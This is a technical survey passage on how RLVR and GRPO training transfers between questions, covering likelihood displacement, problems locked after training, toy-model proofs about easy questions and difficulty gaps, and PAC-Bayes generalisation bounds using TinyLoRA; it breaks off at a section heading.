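A correct response can lose probability even when the model trains on it. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*. For each question, they sampled eight responses, applied one GRPO update on that question alone, measured the change in the log-probability of the correct responses, and then reset the model. The log-probability rose only slightly for many questions, and it fell for a good part of the AIME questions given to a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The team calls this *lazy likelihood displacement*.

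The penalties on incorrect responses were mostly responsible. When Deng and colleagues set the negative advantages to zero, the correct responses gained much more probability on most questions. The smallest gains came on questions where an incorrect response was almost right, or had the right answer in the wrong format. Penalising such a response also penalises the steps it shares with correct ones.

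This is consistent with the identity that makes the average gradients of correct and incorrect responses point in opposite directions, because that identity covers all possible responses and an update uses only eight. Suppose the sampled correct response has gradient (1, 0) and a nearly correct one has gradient (1.5, 1). Rewarding the first and penalising the second equally moves the parameters along (−0.5, −1), which makes the correct response less likely. This requires the incorrect response's gradient to be large as well as similar to the correct one's. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025), a follow-up on models that use tools, derives two matching conditions. The effect grows when incorrect responses resemble correct ones and when the model had assigned the incorrect responses a low probability, since unlikely responses produce larger gradients.

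When Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with the penalties removed altogether, average accuracy was 1.3% lower than with ordinary GRPO, although the correct responses had gained more probability. The likelihood of particular correct responses, whether to the training question or to another one, is a poor guide to the success rate.

### Which problems gain and which lose

Counting successes before and after training avoids this ambiguity. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, compared four RLVR models with the models they started from on 1,060 competition problems, with 128 attempts per problem. One of the four, DeepScaleR-1.5B, had trained on DeepScaleR, which contains none of these problems. Average success rose for every model, by 3.7 to 11.4 percentage points. Over a whole run, the combined influence of the training questions on new competition problems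 was clearly positive on average.

Problems that started with similar success rates ended with rates that differed far more than chance would explain. In an extreme case, the two AIME problems both started with 14 successes, but one rose to 105 and the other fell to 0. For the same model, ProRL-1.5B, 38% of all problems fell outside the range expected if the starting success rate determined the final one, compared with 5% if sampling noise were the only cause.

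Yang offers an explanation based on how a model's errors are distributed. In an idealised form of RLVR, training raises the base model's probabilities to some power, multiplies the results for correct responses by a constant, and rescales everything to add up to 1. With a power of 2 and a constant of 3, success can rise on one problem and fall on another even if the base model answers both correctly 11% of the time. On the first problem, the errors are spread over 89 answers at 1% each. Squaring gives 0.0121 for the correct answer, which the constant triples to 0.0363, and 0.0089 for the wrong answers combined, so success rises to 80%. On the second, a single wrong answer has a probability of 80% and nine others have 1% each. The wrong answers' squares total 0.6409, so success falls to 5%.

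The constant of 3 represents a reward on the question itself. A held-out problem never receives that reward, so training can change the model's answers to it only through the shared parameters. A general tendency to favour the model's most likely answer could still easily carry over from the training questions, and it would hurt performance on problems where that answer is wrong.

Nguyen and colleagues describe a "winner-take-all" effect, in which training improves performance on problems the base model already solves with high probability and neglects or harms the rest. They base this partly on the problems with the largest gains and losses. Yang finds that hard problems improve on average, and that a small minority accounts for the losses, when the fit of success after training to success before it lets problems of equal difficulty behave differently. On the log-odds scale, the slopes of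 this fit are 0.96 and 0.84 for the two models with 1.5 billion parameters. Fitting a single curve, which assumes that problems of equal difficulty behave alike, gives slopes of 1.24 and 1.81. A slope above 1 implies that problems below some level of difficulty gain while harder ones lose, so the single curve appears to support a winner-take-all effect.

Yang calls a problem "locked" if the base model solved it at least once in 128 attempts and the trained model never did. Both 1.5-billion-parameter models had 33 locked problems out of 1,060 (3.1%), and the rates for the two 7-billion-parameter models were 1.3% and 2.1%. Some of these problems are probably locked only by chance. If the base model solved a problem once and the true success rate stayed at 1 in 128 after training, another 128 attempts would all fail 37% of the time. The base model solved 27 problems exactly once, and these account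 for 16 of the 33 locked problems for one 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12 of the 33 for the other.

Many losses are real, though. In an earlier test of ProRL-1.5B on 1,000 other problems, 22 were locked, and 13 remained unsolved after 4,352 attempts. Over 99% of the responses to locked problems ended with a properly formatted answer. In the main test, a single wrong answer made up 51–58% of responses to locked problems, compared with 32% on problems of similar difficulty that the models still solved. The correct answer to one geometry problem is 179/250, and finding it requires noticing that some corner regions overlap. The trained model answered 89/125 in 125 of 128 attempts. Giving ProRL-1.5B the beginning of a correct solution seldom helped. It never recovered in 288 attempts when given the first 128 tokens, and it recovered in 17% of attempts when given the first 4,096.

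The locked problems are also enough to explain the loss at large k. Removing them eliminates the loss for both smaller models, but removing the same number of the hardest problems, chosen without looking at the trained model's results, does not. Neither larger model showed a statistically supported loss.

The size of such losses is uncertain, because a response that hits the length limit counts as wrong and base models tend to write longer responses. On one set of 1,000 problems, DeepScaleR-1.5B never fell behind its base model with a limit of 8,000 tokens, but fell significantly behind with a limit of 32,000. Nguyen and colleagues tested their Qwen models with a limit of 3,072 tokens, so their pass@256 curves could have crossed earlier or later under another limit. Yang also trained the smaller of these Qwen models with four versions of GRPO for 100 updates. On 3,000 new problems with a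 similar length limit, all four fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts per problem. After 4,096 attempts per problem, they had solved 10 to 17 fewer problems than the base model, at most 0.6% of the total.

### Training on one problem at a time

Training on thousands of problems mixes their influences together. In *ReSI-Math*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) came closer to the two-question setting of the sign rule by training Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that also reads images, on a single problem for hundreds of updates before switching to another. Q3 asks for the volume of a prism shown in a figure, Q2 is a variant from the same family of problems, and Q1 belongs to a different family. The table gives the number of correct responses out of 16 before and after each stage.

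| Trained on | Updates | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 500 | 6 → 16 | 5 → 5 | 4 → 2 |
| Q2 | 500 | 16 → 8 | 5 → 16 | 2 → 7 |
| Q3 | 650 | 8 → 11 | 16 → 16 | 7 → 16 |
| Q1 again | 200 | 11 → 16 | 16 → 5 | 16 → 9 |

Training on Q2 improved accuracy on the related question Q3 and reduced it on Q1. Sixteen attempts per question give only a rough estimate, but at every checkpoint after the start of that stage, Q3 scored between 7 and 12 out of 16 and Q1 between 8 and 12, so neither change depends on one unlucky sample. When Cui and colleagues resumed training on Q1, its score recovered fully, but the total for Q2, Q3 and two other variants from their family fell from a combined 64 correct responses out of 64 to 23. Accuracy on a separate set of 192 problems also fell, from 78.1% to 75.0%.

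The sign rule predicts harm in both directions for two questions with negative influence, as seen here. But after only 25 updates of the final stage, the four variants had fallen to 22 out of 64, while Q1 was at 10 out of 16, one below its starting score, so improvement on Q1 did not cause the drop. The cause could have been a general disturbance, since each update used 16 responses to one problem, with no penalty for moving away from the earlier model.

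Results from a smaller version of the model are stronger evidence that such training can leave the range where the first-order argument applies. When Cui and colleagues trained the four-billion-parameter version on its own second problem, success on that problem fell from 10 out of 16 to zero within 200 updates. Success on another problem, from a different family and not in training at the time, rose from 5 to 13. A question's influence on itself cannot be negative for a small enough expected step, so noisy samples, large steps or the optimiser must have overridden the expected effect. Nothing similar happened in the two-billion-parameter version, where success on the first problem reached 16 out of 16 and stayed there throughout training on two problems from other families.

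Ordinary RLVR puts many questions in each batch, so updates that would lower the model's accuracy on one question compete with updates that preserve it. Experiments with single problems therefore probably overstate the harm to expect in a normal run, but they do show that a model can quickly lose a skill that nothing in the batch exercises.

### What makes gradients align

If influence depends on similar gradients, it matters what makes gradients similar. In *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't*, Zheng, Su and colleagues (2026) propose giving extra reward to correct responses whose gradients resemble that of an expert's solution to the same question. They take the gradient of a text's average negative log-probability with respect to the feature vectors that enter the final layer, multiply it entry by entry with those vectors, and average over the text. On six problems, the cosine between the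 resulting vectors for a response and the expert's solution averaged 0.45 when both used the same method and 0.13 when the response used a different correct method. For example, one problem asks for all number bases above 9 in which 17 divides 97, and the expert solved it with modular arithmetic. The cosine averaged 0.41 for responses that also used modular arithmetic and 0.09 for those that searched through the bases.

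This fits the idea that a shared method makes gradients align, but it is weak evidence about transfer between questions, because two solutions to one question that use the same method also share many intermediate numbers. The measure also excludes everything below the final layer, and in Tomihari's analysis only changes below that layer can link two cases that need different tokens.

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, compared different questions and found that the similarity of their gradients depended much more on answer format than on the task. They rewrote questions from five benchmarks, including GSM8K, in seven formats, such as true or false, multiple choice and structured data, and compared the gradients in eight models. After a correction for noise within each dataset, gradients for questions from different benchmarks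 in the same format had a cosine of about 0.4, while those for questions from the same benchmark in different classes of format had a cosine of about zero.

Kim and colleagues used gradients from supervised fine-tuning, computed only on the tokens of the given answer. These answers contain no reasoning, so most of what a model can learn from them is format. RLVR instead follows the difference between the average gradients of correct and incorrect responses. Once the model formats nearly every response properly, both groups share the format and its contribution largely cancels. But if a base model often fails because of its format, format is part of what separates correct responses from incorrect ones. Training would then reinforce the correct format, which could improve results on any question that requires it, whatever the subject.

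*TRAPO*, a method by Yang and colleagues, identifies questions whose success rates move together during training, without using gradients. It records each question's success rate at every pass through the data and computes the cosine between that curve and the average curve of questions with known answers. Questions without known answers join the training only if their curves match the average well enough, with the model's most common answer serving as the reference. The 10% of these questions with the best-matching curves scored over 40% higher than the worst-matching 10%. With *TRAPO*, training on 1,000 questions with known answers and 3,000 without gave an average of 42.6% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 39.4% for the 1,000 alone.

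The selection is useful, but it is weak evidence that the matched questions help one another. The model eventually trains on the selected questions, so their gains are partly direct. Because success rates are never negative, even curves with very different shapes can have a high cosine. A curve rising through 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 has a cosine of 0.93 with a flat curve and 0.71 with its own reverse. For a question without a known answer, the recorded "success rate" is only agreement with the most common answer, which would also rise if the model were settling on a wrong answer.

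### Consequences for the sign argument

A GRPO update can make even the correct responses it rewards less likely. There is therefore little reason to accept *TRAPO*'s claim (Proposition A.6) that an update makes every correct response to a similar question more likely.

The evidence much better supports the weaker claim that the average influence on similar questions is positive. The gains on Yang's competition problems and on the benchmarks of Nguyen and colleagues would be hard to explain if harmful influences were as strong as helpful ones. But these gains are totals over whole training runs, so they cannot show which training question helped which test problem, or whether negative influence from particular questions caused the locked problems. Step size and sampling noise also matter more than the first-order formula suggests, at least when the model trains on one problem at a time.

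None of these studies calculates the inner product of two questions' success-rate gradients and then checks whether training on one changes the other as predicted. Most don't sort competition mathematics questions into families that share a method. *ReSI-Math* comes closest to a test within a family. It found that training on Q2 raised success on Q3, but this is a single pair of prism problems tested in one model.

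## Proofs in simplified models: which training questions lead to a general method

The sign rule covers one small training step and does not predict the outcome of hundreds of them. Several groups of theorists have therefore analysed whole training runs, using tasks with a known correct method and models so simple that a few numbers describe their behaviour. They derive conditions on the training questions or the base model that determine whether a run ends in a general method.

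### Why some training questions must be easy

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a puzzle with two chains of n numbers each. For n = 4, the chains might be 3→7→1→5 and 8→2→6→4. The prompt lists the six arrows in any order and then gives a starting number, say 7. The model writes one number after another until it writes 5 or 4, the two ends. The reward depends only on this last number. It is 1 for 5, the end of the chain that contains 7, and 0 for 4.

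Assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory, a transformer (the kind of network behind most language models) with a fixed number of layers cannot reliably name the right end in a single step if the chains are long enough. If the model can write intermediate numbers, one layer is enough, because the model can then follow the arrows. But it can also earn almost the full reward by wandering back and forth on the right chain until it happens to reach the end, so the reward alone does not single out the direct method.

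The proof about training uses a one-layer transformer without softmax in its attention, the part that determines how much weight each arrow gets. Only the attention parameters change, and they start out treating all numbers alike. Training follows the exact average gradient over all possible puzzles, which preserves this symmetry, so three parameters are enough to describe the model: the weight on arrows that leave the current number, on arrows that lead to it, and on all other arrows. These weights determine how often the model steps forward, steps back or jumps elsewhere. The crucial assumption is that the base model already steps forward more often than back, by a fixed margin. It must also have at least a fixed chance of jumping to the other chain.

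A simple version of the argument leaves out backward steps. Suppose the model steps forward with probability f and otherwise jumps, after which it is equally likely to finish at either end. If it starts k steps from the correct end, its success rate is ½ + ½f^k, which rises with f at a rate of ½k·f^(k−1).

| Steps to the end | Success at f = 0.8 | Rate at f = 0.8 | Success at f = 0.99 | Rate at f = 0.99 |
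|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 0.8 | 99% | 0.99 |
| 100 | 50% | 0.00000001 | 68% | 18 |

Raising f helps on every puzzle, so the influence between any two puzzles is positive, but the long puzzles contribute almost nothing until training on the short ones has raised f. The same reasoning suggests why training favours direct routes. As long as the model sometimes jumps, each extra step is another chance to land on the wrong chain.

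Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that if a fixed share c of the training puzzles start within a fixed distance of the end, then after a training time of order n²/(cε²), every step is a forward step with probability at least 1 − ε, wherever the puzzle starts. Any positive share is enough, but halving c doubles this bound on the training time. The theorem also requires all other training puzzles to start far from the end, with none at intermediate distances. The team considers this requirement a by-product of the proof.

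Without easy puzzles, training makes almost no progress. If every training puzzle starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain's length from the end, the distribution of the model's responses stays within ε of its starting point until time ε²e^(κn), for some positive constant κ. Neither theorem covers intermediate cases, such as a training set whose easiest puzzles start √n steps from the end.

Ran-Milo and colleagues saw the same pattern in one-layer models without most of these simplifications, and in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an ordinary language model. They trained Qwen on systems of equations in which each variable depends on others, and tested it on systems of complexity 15. Accuracy was 52.9% after training only on complexity 15, 96.2% after training on an even mixture of complexities 1 to 15, and 91.6% when the mixture stopped at 10. Easy questions also helped in a further test that kept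 the number of complexity levels and the share of the hardest questions constant, so greater variety alone does not explain the gain.

However, training only on very easy questions failed. The theorem does not predict this failure, because it allows c = 1, where every training puzzle is easy. In the three-parameter model, any way of mastering easy puzzles also works on hard ones, but a language model may well have shortcuts that work only on easy questions.

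### Gaps in the range of difficulty

Even with easy questions in the mixture, progress can stall if the next easiest are much harder. *On the Learning Dynamics of RLVR at the Edge of Competence* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a task that resembles working out the state of a Rubik's cube after L turns. There are d possible states, and the reward depends only on the final state. The model is a one-layer transformer with a frozen component that already applies a single turn almost without error. Its attention component initially weights all L turns equally and has to learn to find the right turn at each step.

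Symmetry again makes all steps alike. Let Δ be the probability of the correct next state minus the probability of an unrelated one. Once the model favours the correct turn clearly enough over the others in the prompt,

success ≈ 1/d + (1 − 1/d)Δ^L,

and the gradient is proportional to Δ^L(1 − Δ). The factor Δ^L keeps the gradient small for questions that are still too long, and 1 − Δ shrinks it for questions the model has mastered. All lengths share the same attention parameters, so progress on short questions raises Δ on long ones too. If Δ is 0.8 for every length, the model solves about a third of five-turn questions. Questions with 15 turns then provide about 11% as much signal as those with five, and questions with 35 turns about 0.1%. In the actual model the difference is larger, because attention is spread more thinly over a longer list.

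Training on questions of a single length L works when L is at most a constant C, which depends on the frozen component. When L is above 2C, the initial success rate is about 1/d, the same as random guessing, and the gradient is exponentially small in L. SFT, which gives feedback on every step, can still learn many of these longer questions.

Huang and colleagues study mixtures in which each length is R times the previous one, and measure the wait between 99% success on one length and the first 1% on the next. If R grows with d, the wait is of order d^(C−1). If R is a constant of at least 2, the wait is at most of order d^(CR/(C+R)−1). Both expressions omit logarithms and the same factor for step size and maximum length. With C = 10, the exponent is 9 if R grows with d and about 0.67 if R = 2. In both cases, success rises quickly after the wait.

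A wide gap therefore delays learning but does not prevent it, because short questions continue to sharpen the attention after the model has almost mastered them. This is consistent with the theorem by Ran-Milo and colleagues, which guarantees learning in polynomial time even with a gap between easy and hard puzzles.

In a small-scale experiment, a model trained on lengths 5, 15 and 45 progressed from one to the next, but a model trained on lengths 5 and 35 stayed near zero on the longer questions. Huang and colleagues also trained two Qwen models to multiply. The 1.5-billion-parameter model exceeded 90% within 100 updates when trained only on three-digit or only on four-digit numbers, but stayed at zero for 1,000 updates on five-digit numbers. When the training mixture had small gaps between lengths, the harder lengths improved one after another. When the gaps were large, the hardest length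 stayed at zero. Both mixtures for the smaller model ended at nine digits, but the comparison is not quite fair for the larger model, because its large-gap mixture went up to 18 digits and its small-gap mixture only to ten.

These models are much simpler than a language model that reads a problem and chooses how to solve it. In the arrow puzzle, the only choice is where to step next, and in the state-tracking task, the frozen component does all the calculation. Huang and colleagues note that hard questions in practice may also require rarer skills, which their theory does not cover.

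The structure of the task also affects how far training generalises. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) studied training on written-out steps instead of rewards. When exactly one action led from any given state to any other, as in the state-tracking task, training on short problems carried over to much longer ones. When many actions could lead from one state to the same next state, it carried over only to lengths within a constant multiple of the training length. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a small transformer trained to search trees of depth one and two can learn a method that also works on deeper trees.

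### When training settles on the wrong procedure

In the arrow puzzle, the base model already slightly favoured the right method. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) shows that a base model with the wrong preferences can lead training to the wrong method. The model in this paper answers in S steps and at each step chooses one of several ready-made operations, such as copying a digit or multiplying two. Training changes only how often it chooses each operation at each step, and uses only the responses that end in a correct answer.

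The *task-advantage ratio* of an operation at a given step is

ρ = P(correct answer | the model chooses the operation) / P(correct answer | it chooses another).

Barzilai and colleagues prove that one update changes the operation's score, on average, by

ηγ² × P(chosen | correct answer) × (1 − P(chosen)) × (1 − 1/ρ),

where η is the step size and γ a fixed scale. An operation therefore gains if ρ is above 1 and loses if ρ is below 1. A habit likewise spreads if it succeeds more often than the average response, and here the same principle applies to single steps.

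Training reaches a success rate of at least 1 − ε with high probability if the right operation has a ratio of at least 1 + α at every step, every wrong one has a ratio below 1, and this remains true whenever the model is at least as likely as the base model to choose each right operation. The number of updates required grows roughly as S² and in proportion to 1 + 1/α. If a wrong step still leaves a 50% chance of a correct answer, α is at least 1 and learning is fast. Learning is much slower on a parity problem, in which the model must find out which of d bits determine the answer. Any wrong selection of bits gives the right answer half the time, so one correct choice helps only if all the others are correct too. For a base model that chooses at random, α is 1/2^(d−1), or about 1 in 500,000 for 20 bits.

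Proposition 6.3 in the paper gives a case where the base model decides the outcome. The question is a single digit, 1 or 2, equally often. The response consists of two digits. "1, 1" is always correct, "2, 2" is correct only when the question is 1, and mixed responses are always wrong. The base model writes 1 with probability p at each step, whatever the question. If it writes 1 at one step, it succeeds with probability p, because the other digit must also be 1. If it writes 2, it succeeds with probability (1 − p)/2, because the other digit must be 2 and the question must be 1. Hence

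ρ = 2p/(1 − p),

which equals 1 at exactly p = 1/3. The overall success rate is p² + (1 − p)²/2, which has its minimum at the same point. Training moves p away from 1/3 in whichever direction it already lies:

| p in the base model | ρ for writing 1 | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.22 | 41.5% | 50% |
| 0.30 | 0.86 | 33.5% | 50% |
| 1/3 | 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
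| 0.40 | 1.33 | 34.0% | 100% |

The base model with p = 0.10 has the best score before training but ends up at only 50%. The third row assumes exact average updates, since any noise would push p to one side. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) describes a related effect in a toy model with graded rewards, where training first reinforces a likely but second-best action and neglects a better one that the model rarely tries.

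The sign rule explains the threshold. Success is p² + (1 − p)² on question 1 and p² on question 2. When p is below ½, an update on question 1 lowers p and an update on question 2 raises it, so the two questions have negative influence on each other. The threshold is the value of p at which these updates cancel. If question 2 makes up a share w of the training questions, the same calculation gives a threshold of (1 − w)/(2 − w). If 90% of the training questions are question 2, a base model must start with p above about 0.09. If none are, it must start above 0.5, and a model that starts lower ends with 100% success on question 1 and 0% on question 2, which it never saw in training.

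The threshold of 1/3 also depends on the training algorithm. The proof weights each question by how often the model solves it, so question 1 counts for more. In the setup the paper describes, however, the model retries each question until it succeeds, which gives both questions equal weight. In that case p rises from any starting value between 0 and 1, so there is no threshold. GRPO with large groups divides each question's gradient by √(p(q)(1−p(q))). Setting the sum of these gradients to zero gives 4p² − 5p + 1 = 0, so the threshold is 1/4. The paper does not calculate the threshold for either case, but both results suggest that giving more weight to rarely solved questions makes training less likely to settle on a half-right procedure.

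Real models choose their steps after reading the question, so they could learn to write "2, 2" for one question and "1, 1" for the other, which the abstract model cannot do. Barzilai and colleagues defend the abstract model by arguing that RLVR mostly selects among skills a language model already has, but they leave open whether anyone can measure the task-advantage ratio in a real language model.

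### Does the base model set a ceiling?

Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion: GRPO only reweights what the base model can already produce. They consider an objective equal to the success rate minus β times a penalty for moving away from the base model, and calculate the best possible distribution of responses to each question. That distribution multiplies the probability of every correct response by a = e^(1/β) and then rescales everything to add up to 1. If the base model solves a question with probability Q, the new success rate is

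aQ / (1 − Q + aQ).

A success rate of zero stays at zero. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives the same result from equations for how success changes over time. Starting from a positive rate, training can raise success a long way. With β = 0.1, a is about 22,000, so a question with a success rate of 0.1% could reach 96%, and one with a success rate of one in a million could reach 2%. Without the penalty, which many training recipes leave out, any positive rate could in principle reach 100%, though in practice the difficulty is sampling a first correct response.

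The other proofs do not contradict this result, since they all start from a positive chance of success. The proofs differ in their assumptions about how questions are linked. Ni and colleagues optimise the responses to each question separately, so training on one question cannot affect another. Their formula also multiplies the probability of every correct response to a question by the same factor, so lucky guesses and sound solutions keep their relative probabilities. In the arrow-puzzle model, all puzzles share three parameters, and training replaces lucky routes with direct ones. Training on easy puzzles also improves success on hard ones whose own training signal is initially negligible.

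Such complete sharing is unrealistic in the opposite way. None of these three models can store a separate answer for each training question, so the proofs show which general procedure training favours, but do not show that training would favour a general procedure over memorised answers. The proofs also assume either exact averages over all possible questions or fresh questions at every update, so they do not address how well a fixed, finite training set represents the remaining questions. Other methods, such as PAC-Bayes bounds, address that.

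To test their view, Ni and colleagues trained transformers with 45 million parameters from scratch on short strings of characters. One operation replaces each character according to a fixed table, and another rotates the string. They pretrained each model on 67 million examples, then used 2,000 for SFT and 1,000 for GRPO. They varied how much of the pretraining data was of the same question type as the test.

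| Type of question in the test | Accuracy after GRPO with no such pretraining data | Gain from GRPO with some such data |
|---|---|---|
| Three replacements, after one and two | 0% | 8% to 39%, rising with the share of data |
| Seven characters, after five and six | 0% | up to 21% |
| A new set of characters | 0% | up to 30% |
| Both operations together, after each alone | 0% | up to 10% |

The zeros do not refute the theorems about easy questions. The models had nearly mastered the question types they knew, so they could gain little from further GRPO on those. Training directly on the unfamiliar type gave no signal if every response failed. With the new characters, the model also had no information about which replacements were correct.

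The one exception was that models pretrained on only two- and three-step questions scored 0% on one-step questions, yet GRPO on one-step questions improved accuracy by 6%. The base model must have had a small chance of success that the initial test missed. The longer questions already included the single step, so the model had the relevant skill even though the question type was new.

These networks are closer in design to real language models than the ones in the proofs, but they are tiny and can do only one kind of task. A version with 500 million parameters also failed on the new characters without earlier exposure to them. Training on a large part of the internet exposes a base model to far more methods and formats, so it should less often start with almost no chance of success.

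## Statistical guarantees for unseen questions from the same distribution

The proofs about simplified models do not show how well success on a finite training set carries over to new questions. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) uses a trained model's success on the available questions to calculate a lower limit on its success on new ones. This limit is well above the base model's score.

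Other theory of this kind usually gives only a rate. For example, *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves that the number of sampled responses an algorithm called KimiPO needs to reach a target error ε grows at most as ε^(−7/2), ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the target error multiplies this limit by about 11, but the result gives no figure for a particular model.

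### Why a short description limits memorisation

If a model is fixed before it is tested on m independently drawn questions, then by Hoeffding's inequality its test score exceeds its true success rate by more than t with probability at most e^(−2mt²). With 1,000 questions, there is at most a 5% chance that the score is more than about 4 percentage points too high.

Training breaks the assumption, because it picks the model after seeing the questions. The usual remedy is to demand a reliable score for every model that training could have produced. With N candidates, the risks add up to at most N·e^(−2mt²), and keeping this total at δ gives

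t = √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / (2m)).

A model with four billion parameters of 16 bits each can take 2^(64 billion) forms, so ln N is about 44 billion. With 456,285 questions, t is about 220, although a success rate cannot exceed 1. Researchers call such a guarantee *vacuous* because it is true but gives no information. Older complexity measures that grow with the number of parameters, such as the VC dimension, also give vacuous guarantees for models this large.

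But everyone already has the base model, so only the change to it needs describing. If a file of C bits specifies the change, there are at most 2^C candidates, however large the model is. If questions have unpredictable true-or-false answers, a 4,000-bit file can store the answers to 1,000 of them, so a perfect score on those 1,000 doesn't show that the model will do well on unseen questions. The same file can store fewer than 1% of the answers to 456,285 such questions, and by the formula the best 4,000-bit file would almost certainly score less than 6 percentage points above chance on them.

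The length of the file does not have to be fixed in advance. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) explains the standard solution, a *prior*, which is a set of weights on the candidates chosen without looking at the data. The Solomonoff prior gives a model with a K-bit description a weight of about 2^(−K). Each candidate receives a share of the risk δ in proportion to its weight, so a longer description gets a larger penalty. Bounds built on such a prior belong to the *PAC-Bayes* family (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) used such a bound to obtain the first informative guarantees for pretraining, and Zhu and colleagues adapt that method to RLVR.

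### Fixing the randomness in advance

A given model has a definite loss on a given text in pretraining, but in RLVR the same model may answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time, and the distribution of its responses changes whenever the model does. The *Gumbel-max trick* separates the randomness from the model. For every token in the vocabulary, it draws a random number from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, and adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability. It then chooses the token with the largest sum. This selects each token with exactly the probability the model gives it.

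Suppose the model is about to write either "4", with probability 0.7, or "6", with probability 0.3, and the random numbers are 0.2 and 1.5. Adding each random number to the natural log of the matching probability gives −0.36 + 0.2 = −0.16 for "4" and −1.20 + 1.5 = 0.30 for "6". The model writes "6" because its sum is larger. If training then changes the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, the same random numbers give sums of −0.02 and −0.11, and the model writes "4".

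Once the noise for every position is fixed, the question, the noise and the model together determine the whole response. We can therefore treat a question and its noise as a single data point, whose distribution is the same for every candidate model, as the counting argument requires. This also works when a model queries a database over several turns, provided the database always returns the same result for the same query.

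### The bound, term by term

Let S be the model's average success on m questions with n responses to each. Theorem 1 in the paper states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate model satisfies

success on new questions ≥ S − (1 + 1/√n) · √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / (2m)).

The term C ln 2 corresponds to ln N in the earlier formula. The small term 2 ln C comes from having to mark where the description ends, and ln(2/δ) reflects the chosen confidence level. In the factor at the front, the 1 accounts for chance variation in which questions the training set contains, and 1/√n for chance variation in the sampled responses.

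Computing S exactly would take 29 million responses, 64 for each of 456,285 questions. Corollary 1 therefore allows an estimate from a random subsample of m₀ questions. It replaces ln(2/δ) with ln(3/δ) and subtracts a further √(ln(3/δ)/(2m₀)). The description length doesn't appear in this extra term because the choice of subsample doesn't affect which model the training produces.

Take a description of 4,000 bits, 456,285 training questions, 64 responses each, a subsample of 4,096 and δ = 0.05:

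- The sum under the root is 2,772.6 + 16.6 + 4.1 = 2,793.3.
- The main penalty is 1.125 × √(2,793.3 / 912,570) ≈ 0.062.
- The subsampling penalty is √(4.1 / 8,192) ≈ 0.022.

The total is about 0.085, so a model that scores 60% on the subsample has a guaranteed success rate of at least 51.5% on new questions. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to the penalty. The number of training questions affects it far more. With 1,000 questions, the main penalty alone is 1.33, so the guarantee is vacuous. It takes about 1,770 questions to bring that penalty down to 1.

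### LoRA, TinyLoRA and training with 13 parameters

A useful guarantee requires a change to the model that fits into a few thousand bits. Most of a language model's parameters sit in large tables called weight matrices. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) leaves each matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + AB,

where A has r columns and B has r rows. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, r = 1 means 8,000 trainable numbers instead of 16 million. Across a model with eight billion parameters, that still comes to about three million.

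Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, introduced *TinyLoRA* to go much lower. It uses

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ.

U, Σ and V come from W and describe the r directions in which it acts most strongly. The P matrices are random and stay fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to v_u. Several weight matrices can share these numbers, so a whole model can have as few as one trainable number.

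With GRPO and 13 trainable parameters, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 76% to 91% on held-out GSM8K problems, and with 120 parameters it reached 95%. SFT reached only 83% and 84% with the same parameter counts. The 13 parameters occupy 208 bits, or one bit for every 36 of the 7,500 training problems, so they cannot store a list of answers. Training must therefore have made a change that helps with many problems at once.

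The same result is also relevant to the sign rule. Two random gradients are almost at right angles when a model has billions of trainable parameters, but with only 13 their cosine is typically about 0.28 in size. Training on one problem then almost inevitably affects others, so average success can rise only if the helpful effects outweigh the harmful ones.

How much the model learned is less clear. In a second set of experiments by Morris and colleagues, with harder training problems and a different evaluation setup, the same model started at 88.2% on GSM8K and reached 91.8% with 13 parameters. Much of the 15-point gain in the first experiment may therefore reflect how that setup prompted or scored the untrained model. The harder tests leave more room for improvement:

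| Trainable numbers | MATH-500 | Average of six mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.6% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 74.6% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 76.6% | 53.2% |
| All 7.6 billion | 78.2% | 55.2% |

On average, 13 numbers deliver about two thirds of the gain from training every parameter.

Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the necessary knowledge and that training mainly changes its style, for instance by lengthening its solutions. They also suggest that SFT needs more capacity because the model has to learn the whole written solution, including wording irrelevant to correctness, whereas a 0-or-1 reward carries at most one bit per response. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trainable parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, possibly because Qwen's pretraining had included similar problems. All these experiments used mathematics.

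### The guarantee for a four-billion-parameter model

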